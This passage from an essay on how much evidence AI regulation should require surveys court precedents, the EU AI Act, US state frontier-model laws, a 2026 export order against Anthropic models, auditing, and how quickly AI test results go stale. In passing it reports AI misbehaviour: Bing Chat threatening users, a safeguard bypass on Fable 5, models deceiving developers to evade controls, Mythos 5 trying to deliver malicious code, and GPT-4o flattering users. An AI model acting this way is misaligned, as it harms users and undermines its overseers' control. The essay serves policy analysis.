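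Their more recent work puts more weight on how society adapts. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want society to become more resilient, which would reduce *H* whatever the value of *p*. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, and the results would make waiting more informative.

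Others put the case more bluntly. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep to existing law until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) that pre-market approval would lead to "technological stagnation". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for an approach grounded in "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a bill on advanced AI in 2024.

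Opponents of early regulation have practical reasons. A legislature that acts early has to guess what will matter, and its guess can stay in the statute for years. Thresholds for training compute, for example, have stayed in place while developers learned to get more capability from less compute. Large companies can afford compliance departments, but a start-up may have to choose between hiring a lawyer and hiring an engineer. And people who would have benefited from a delayed product rarely find out, so they don't complain.

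### The case for acting earlier

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for strong evidence will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others give no warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

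They also think that powerful industries ask for more evidence in order to delay. They set remarks by opponents of AI regulation beside a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, which urged no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and ask readers to guess which is which. They point out that five of the 17 signatories of a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. (The article later gained a general note about unlisted affiliations.)

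*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, tells the fossil fuel story in more detail. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's own researchers later modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

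These histories are good evidence that companies will hide what they know, but weaker evidence for acting when little is known. Studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, so the governments that delayed were mostly ignoring evidence they already had. It is also easy to pick only cases in which the danger turned out to be real. Such a selection would leave out saccharin, a sweetener the FDA proposed banning in 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban, and scientists later found that the tumours came from a mechanism specific to rats.

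The California report has a better argument for acting on hazards with no record of harm, which is that observed harm is only one kind of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues would also count simulations, attempts to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with past technologies. They give the example that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. This example makes the method look more reliable than it is for AI, because the prediction rests on well-understood physics and forecasts about AI don't.

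They also argue that delay can make harm more difficult to prevent, even before anyone is hurt. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were documenting computer crime by the 1970s, but in 1988 a graduate student's program still spread to 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines in a day. By then the insecure design was hard to replace. In the formula, *f* can be large even when most of the damage is years away, because the chance to prevent it easily is disappearing.

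The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this choice an "evidence dilemma" in both its 2025 and 2026 editions. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but a government that waits may be unprepared for the harm or too late to prevent it.

Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in food law. Process regulation limits how they do it, as nutrition labeling rules do. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but see it as a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They note that companies have reason not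 to write dangers down unless they are required to keep records, because lawyers could use the documents against them.

The formula supports this. Suppose needless paperwork would cost $1 million and useful paperwork would prevent $99 million of harm. Requiring the paperwork is then worthwhile if the probability that it is useful is above 1 per cent, and it also helps inform the next decision. Casper and colleagues probably go too far in calling the downside of registration practically negligible, since small requirements add up. They respond to the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter regulation later by arguing that this would happen only if people concluded from the disclosures that stricter regulation was needed.

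Both sides could support much of this. Rishi Bommasani was the first signatory of the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise. He was later a lead writer of the California report and now works with Narayanan and Kapoor. The 2024 article required a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. The two sides disagree more deeply about measures that delay or prohibit a product.

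### The precautionary principle

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This mild version of the precautionary principle follows from the decision rule, because when *H* is large, the rule can justify acting even if *p* is well below 1.

A stricter version of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to introduce something new to prove that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this version forbids everything, including regulation, because regulation can also do harm, for example if people replace a restricted product with something that is also dangerous.

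Leaded petrol is an example. McGarity recounts in *MTBE* that oil companies replaced lead with a group of additives, of which MTBE became the favourite. It was cheap and reduced smog, but by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater. Regulators were still right to act on lead, because it was poisoning children. McGarity concludes that the EPA and Congress missed five chances to prevent or reduce the MTBE crisis, so they should have been more careful about the substitute as well.

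### Where courts have drawn the line

The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and in 1973 the agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol. Nobody could say how much of the lead in a city child's blood came from exhaust and how much from food, water or old paint. A panel of the D.C. Circuit set the order aside because, according to a *Washington Post* article reprinted in the Congressional Record, the EPA had not supplied "definite proof" of harm.

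The full court disagreed, by five votes to four, in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority interpreted "will endanger" to include a significant risk of harm, so the EPA could act before the harm occurred. The judges wrote that agencies must sometimes decide with "little or no evidence at all", although the EPA still had to reason from the facts it had and could not act on a hunch. They also accepted that a lower probability is enough when the possible harm is greater, which is the decision rule in words. *Precautionary Controls*, an article on the ruling, took the close vote as a sign of how hard it is for judges to review action against future harm.

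Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court was more demanding in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. It reasoned that no safe level was known, so the limit should be as low as feasible. A majority of the justices set the new limit aside. Four held that OSHA must first find a significant risk at the existing limit, and that the agency bore the burden of proving it.

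Those four justices required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but the risk itself could be small. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying would clearly not be significant, while a reasonable person might well think that one in a thousand was. Justice Powell agreed that OSHA had not met its burden. According to ELR's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, he would also have required the costs to bear a reasonable relation to the benefits.

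The Fifth Circuit applied a still stricter test in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). After ten years of work, the EPA had banned almost all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Nobody seriously doubted that asbestos kills, but the law required the agency to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately. The court struck down most of the ban because the EPA had not properly compared it with milder measures or looked hard enough at the dangers of substitutes. The judges also objected to spending $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives by banning three of the products. The EPA did not complete another ban under that part of the law until after Congress rewrote it in 2016.

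European judges have been more willing to accept precaution. In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Its own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It ruled that the authorities could act before it was fully clear that a risk was real and serious, and could depart from their committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning one based on conjecture without scientific support, or demand that a product carry zero risk.

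### Which AI hazards would pass

Each court was interpreting a particular law, and none of these laws covers AI models. Similar wording in an AI law might have the following results.

| Hazard | Leaded petrol test: reasoned prediction of significant risk | Benzene test: significant risk more likely than not | Pfizer test: more than hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots worsen delusions | Probably passes | Doubtful, because nobody has measured the extra risk | Passes |
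| Agents break into outside systems | Passes | Probably passes for security tests, unclear for ordinary use | Passes |
| AI helps someone start a pandemic | Probably passes | Doubtful | Probably passes |
| People lose control of an AI system | Could go either way | Probably fails | Could go either way |

The evidence is strongest for the intrusions of 2026, because investigators have logs of what the models did. For a pandemic, an agency could cite models' scores on biology tests and what biologists know about pathogens, which is more than conjecture. But the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, and the agency would struggle to show that the added risk was probably above any given level. For loss of control, the agency's case depends on whether judges would accept small failures of control as scientific support for a prediction about large ones.

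The asbestos test applies to the remedy, so whether an agency meets it depends on what it proposes to do about a hazard. An agency could probably defend requiring incident reports or a warning, which cost little. To defend banning a model, it would have to explain why filters or restricted access wouldn't be enough. It would also have to consider what users would switch to, since a freely downloadable model from abroad might have fewer safeguards than the banned one.

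### An FDA for AI

The most demanding proposal is to make developers of advanced AI get approval before release, as drug companies do. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, so that the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Because companies need the regulator's permission, they test more thoroughly, and the regulator can set rules for the tests. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with an agency whose approval they will need again.

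Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that AI mostly lacks:

- **A clear unit to approve.** A drug is a particular molecule. Developers and customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it isn't obvious when it becomes a new product.
- **Known ways to fail.** Toxicologists know to check the liver, and patients are numerous enough for statistics. AI regulators mostly lack both advantages.
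- **Visible tests.** Drug trials involve hospitals, funders and outside statisticians. An AI company can test a model in private and may keep few records.
- **Visible development.** A secret drug is hard to sell, because doctors must prescribe it and insurers must pay for it. A small laboratory could modify a model unnoticed, though the largest training runs need so much computing power that data centre operators could detect them.

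An unapproved drug can usually sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but someone can steal an AI model before its release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve some training runs as well as releases. The regulator would also need many inspectors. For comparison, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

They leave open the possibility of approval. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, beginning in 1906 with powers to remove products already on sale. They expect AI regulators to learn a lot from registration and incident reports. But they concede that learning in stages has a flaw, since the most severe harms may be hard to recover from.

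The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, takes no position in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) on whether to create a new agency. It concludes that approval would work best for specific applications. An agency could test whether a tool for reading X-rays finds tumours, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against. For such models, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system.

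It also stresses proof that a product works, which the safety debate tends to neglect. The FDA weighs harms against benefits that the company has demonstrated. AI policy has concentrated on harms, and the AI Now Institute argues that regulators also need evidence of benefits to make this trade-off. That evidence would also improve the estimate of *C*, because users lose nothing when a useless product is restricted.

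The institute regards premarket approval as the FDA's main source of power, and finds the agency much weaker once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a supporting study, which found that five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Doctors and insurers provide a second check on drugs by refusing to prescribe or pay for them, and AI has few equivalents. A regulator can also grow too close to the industry. By a 2022 estimate, company fees paid for 65 per cent of the FDA's work.

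Requiring approval before release is easiest to justify when a mistaken release would do great harm, a short delay would do little, and a good test exists. A filter against cyberattacks comes closer to meeting these conditions than a general-purpose model does. An agency that required proof that a general-purpose model was safe against every possible harm would never approve one, but accepting whatever tests were available might give the public false confidence.

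### Judging a standard by its results

A standard of proof is a policy, so governments can check whether it has done more good than harm. The economist Sam Peltzman tried this in 1973 with the law that made American drug companies prove that their drugs worked. He found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, with little sign that the remaining ones were better, and concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. His critics replied that the number had begun to fall before the law passed, and had fallen in other countries too.

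After the benzene ruling, OSHA carried out the risk assessment that the justices wanted and in 1987 again set the limit at 1 part per million. It calculated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at the new one. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, who were critics of the ruling, estimated in 1989 that the delay in lowering the limit would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths. But the ruling also made OSHA find out how large the risk was, and its later regulations had a firmer basis. The decision on leaded petrol, which required less proof, looks better in hindsight. As refiners cut their use of lead by about half between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

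One good or bad outcome proves little, because luck affects how any single decision turns out. A fair test would cover many decisions made under the same standard, including refusals, whose harms agencies seldom hear about.

AI regulators could prepare for such a test from the start by recording how likely they think each harm is when they make a decision, then checking later how often they were right. Where states or countries set different standards, researchers could compare the results. This would work for common harms such as fraud or faulty medical advice. For pandemics and loss of control, regulators would have to use intermediate results, such as how often a model passed its tests but was later found to have a dangerous capability they had missed.

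## What proof AI laws and company frameworks require today

No American or European law yet requires developers to prove to a regulator that a frontier model (one at or near the most capable of its time) is safe before they release it. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The European Union goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models, but they don't need its permission to release one.

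### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above its compute threshold. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

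The law doesn't specify how likely a harm must be to count as "foreseeable and material", or how sure the developer must be that a model is safe enough. The developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

The provision that comes closest to setting a standard for the evidence itself is the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that wrongly claimed in good faith that its model couldn't help anyone build a weapon would not break the law if its tests had given it reasonable grounds for the claim. The legislature didn't specify how much testing is enough, so a court might have to decide.

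New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025 set a vague but real safety standard. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that standard with duties close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's revenue threshold.

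The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. A low standard of proof makes sense for reports, as it does for the FDA's drug warnings. But both states define these incidents narrowly, and most kinds require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 2026 break-ins during security tests injured nobody, so most of them probably wouldn't have qualified, although they are some of the best evidence about loss of control.

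Illinois adds an outside audit through its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

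The law firm Cooley (2026) interprets this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is true in a limited sense, since an auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run. But the law has the auditor assess compliance, and a company with lax thresholds could comply fully.

### The European Union's rules

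The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on the developer. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to demand information, order changes and levy fines, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*. Fines for these developers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

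A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the amendments did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models.

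The code of practice comes closest to requiring a safety case. A company that signs it must set in advance the level of risk it will accept, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report justifying that conclusion. Because of the margin, greater uncertainty should make release harder to justify, but the company proposes the criteria, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. Companies may also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

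| Law | What the developer must show | To whom | How strongly | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | It has assessed and reduced systemic risks; under the code, the remaining risk is acceptable | AI Office | State-of-the-art evaluation; the code adds a safety margin | AI Office |
| California | It has a framework and follows it | Public, with some reports to the state | No set level; statements must be honest and reasonable | Attorney General |
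| New York, from 2027 | Much the same, in more detail | Public and a new state office | Much the same | State office and Attorney General |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Much the same | Public, auditor and state | Substantial compliance | Independent auditor and Attorney General |

### How Washington withdrew two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order directed agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted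 partners. The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold makes sense.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

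The government did not publish the order or its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Neither account compared how much Fable 5 and its rivals helped an attacker, which an independent tester could have done.

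Bloomberg published the order on 16 June. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on one company without public comment. The regulation Commerce cited lets it act on an "unacceptable risk" that something will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

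Courts would find it hard to review the evidence. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review, so judges ordinarily can't consider whether such a decision was arbitrary or capricious. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June argues that someone who types a question and gets an answer has not received an export, because the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. The Harvard essay finds this argument strong. Commerce could reply that a rival can use enough answers to train a copy of the model. It could also reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, a theory Rozenshtein considers arguable.

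On 26 June, the US Commerce Department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 after finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Its letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), contains no test for whether a safeguard is appropriate. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

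If the danger was as serious as Sacks claimed, the government had a case for acting on thin evidence, because attackers could have used the model while officials waited for a proper study, and it could reverse the restriction, as it did within three weeks. But this doesn't justify keeping the reasons secret afterwards. Two think tanks that usually disagree about regulation objected to the result. The liberal Center for American Progress called the emerging system de facto licensing. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argued that Commerce had imposed the mandatory approval that the June order disclaimed.

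Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Governments have not yet set a standard for dangerous capabilities, so companies set their own in their frameworks. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

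A company needs less evidence to treat a model as having reached a threshold than to prove that it has. Anthropic first did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In a small trial, people using the model scored 63 per cent on average for their plans to acquire a biological weapon, compared with 25 per cent for people who had only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it applied stricter safeguards. OpenAI took the same approach that July with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. It added safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

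This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe. The rule is sensible when the precaution is a filter, because a mistake mainly inconveniences biologists with legitimate questions.

The judgement on Mythos 5.2 is a rule-out claim, so it depends on how likely the tests were to detect the capability. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. This doubt matters more at this threshold because a novel pathogen could do more damage than a known one, so a smaller chance of one should justify precautions.

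The state laws can make Anthropic follow its framework, but they don't specify how cautious the company must be. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### How far an auditor takes the company's word

Outsiders who read that a company has passed an audit also need to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor checks more independently and examines the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

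Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as a baseline for frontier AI. In January 2026 they described this level as the peak of current practice. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, where auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

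The levels measure how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, and a high level doesn't mean a model is safe. An auditor could establish at level 4 that a company's safeguards were terrible. Illinois's rules on access might support a level 2 audit, but the law doesn't specify a level, so two companies could publish similar-looking reports based on very different amounts of checking.

Illinois also lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. It bans financial interests between them and payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, and a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies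 and could gain from a market for AI audits.

### What evidence reaches regulators

American agencies must usually invite public comments before issuing a rule, and anyone can submit evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter.

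Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues say this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. They also find little sign that companies use comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

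The first conclusion is fair, but counting citations is a crude way to measure evidence. A company's most useful evidence may be its own test results or usage records, which it can describe without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports that commenters attached to their submissions, and those reports might have contained some of this evidence. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, including lobbying and testimony to Congress.

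About 42 per cent of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed when the commenter cited them. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 were later published in a peer-reviewed venue. Regulators who ignored preprints would miss much of the recent research on AI, but if they accept them, their own staff must do more to find mistakes. Such checking also matters when commenters cite their own research. In that part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters produced more than half of all self-citations, and when businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints.

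### The evidence behind the AI Act's risk classes

The European Commission consulted the public before it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems into four classes, ranging from banned to almost unregulated. In *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022) argue that the Commission had largely settled on this plan already and that the evidence it gathered did not support it. Most respondents wanted separate rules for each sector, but the Commission proposed one law for all of them. Only 21.63 per cent endorsed its definition of "high-risk". Grozdanovski and De Cooman also argue that the Commission had not shown that the dangers of AI fall into four grades.

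Their last point is the strongest. The 21.63 per cent figure is less damaging than it looks, because 63 per cent of respondents didn't answer the question and fewer than 5 per cent disagreed. Of those who agreed or disagreed, 83 per cent agreed. In any case, a consultation mostly shows what people think. Even unanimous agreement wouldn't establish how often recruitment software harms applicants, or whether it does more harm than a system the Commission put in a lower class.

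The final Act made the classes less rigid. In most cases a company can argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, if it documents its reasons. The list is therefore partly a presumption of high risk that the company has the burden of rebutting.

Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) offer an explanation in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*: EU rules on chemicals or food deal with physical harm that scientists can measure, whereas the AI Act's risk classes largely concern violations of human rights, which are difficult to quantify. This can also serve as a defence, since a legislature can forbid employers to reject applicants because of their ethnicity without a dose-response curve, as long as it has an argument that doing so violates a right.

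That justifies a rule against discrimination, but not every decision about which systems to regulate. Whether a particular hiring tool discriminates is still a factual question that researchers can test. The defence is also much weaker for the Act's rules on systemic risk. A pandemic, for example, is a physical harm, and regulators need evidence to judge whether a model makes one more likely.

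## How long evidence about an AI system stays valid

Most of these laws and frameworks call for evidence around the time a company releases a model. A test result that was accurate at release can be misleading a year later, because by then most people use a newer model, or the same model with better tools.

### From model release to published result

Three randomised trials show how quickly results become outdated. The first is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. In the second, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what they should do, with or without a chatbot's help. In the third, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed programmers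 on tasks with and without AI.

| Trial | Newest model, and its release | Data collected | Published | Model's age by then | Newer large models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | GPT-5, August 2025 | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months | At least 8 |
| Medical advice | GPT-4o, May 2024 | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months | At least 19 |
| Programming | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | 4 to 5 months | At least 6 |

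The last column counts only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and leaves out small and experimental versions. For the programming trial, the table uses the newer of the two models participants mainly used. Hong and colleagues worked quickly, adding GPT-5 during the trial on the day it came out, but Anthropic released another model the day before they posted their results. Bean and colleagues' paper appeared in the same month that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

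These delays are typical. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that tested language models and found that the newest model in each was a median of 474 days old. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97 per cent came out after that successor.

Slow peer review is only a small part of the reason that studies are out of date when they are published. Among journal articles published after the model they studied had a successor, 81 per cent were submitted after the successor's release. The model that Bean and colleagues studied was almost a year old when they submitted their paper.

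Researchers also often choose old models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the median randomised trial of language models in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, and that 62 per cent of the trials tested model families that their developers no longer updated. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study, though there were only 22 such trials. If that finding holds up, researchers could get evidence that is much more current without giving up randomisation.

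Readers may not notice how old the evidence is. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimate that about half of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A legislator who reads that "AI can't diagnose patients" may be reading about a chatbot that is no longer available.

ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, illustrates how much can change during such a delay. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Those eight months are about half of Gabashvili's median delay, so a paper reporting the March scores could easily appear after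 models had improved this much.

The same model scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. So a finding that a model can't do something may become outdated if someone finds a better way to run that same model.

### Findings of danger last longer than findings of safety

If researchers show that a model can help a novice grow a virus, a more capable successor probably can too. A reader made this point in a comment on SecureBio's essay about evaluations, and added that once a model has crossed a threshold, the question for later models is whether the safeguards hold. Evidence that a model can't help a novice doesn't apply to its successor, which may have the knowledge the earlier model lacked.

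Suppose that no model yet has some dangerous skill and that each new large model has a 10 per cent chance of being the first to have it. The 10 per cent is invented, and the real chance would vary from model to model. Eight more models were released before Hong and colleagues posted their results, and after that many, the chance that none has the skill is only 43 per cent. A regulator who relied on the original test to conclude that no model has the skill would probably be wrong, even if the test was perfect.

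This is a reason for the law to treat the two kinds of finding differently. A developer should have to test a new model again rather than claim it is safe because the old one was, and should have to explain what removed any dangerous capability it claims the new model has lost.

Some findings of danger do expire, mostly because danger depends on more than what a model can do. New safeguards can keep users from reaching a capability that the model still has. Training can also change how a model tends to behave, and its behavior doesn't necessarily get worse as it becomes more capable. For example, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code far less often than Mythos 5 had, so a finding about misconduct can expire as fast as a finding of safety.

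Companies also withdraw models. Evidence that GPT-4o flattered its users became less relevant to most people once OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. Withdrawal can also make old findings impossible to check. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts papers that came out after the model they used had been retired. But evidence about a withdrawn model can still matter, because companies can restore access and cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Anthropic, for example, ended public access to Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 and restored it for paying customers a month later.

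The third exception is that people change how they use AI. METR's first trial found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including 10 from the first. The returning programmers were an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI, although the data were compatible with anything from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower (METR 2026).

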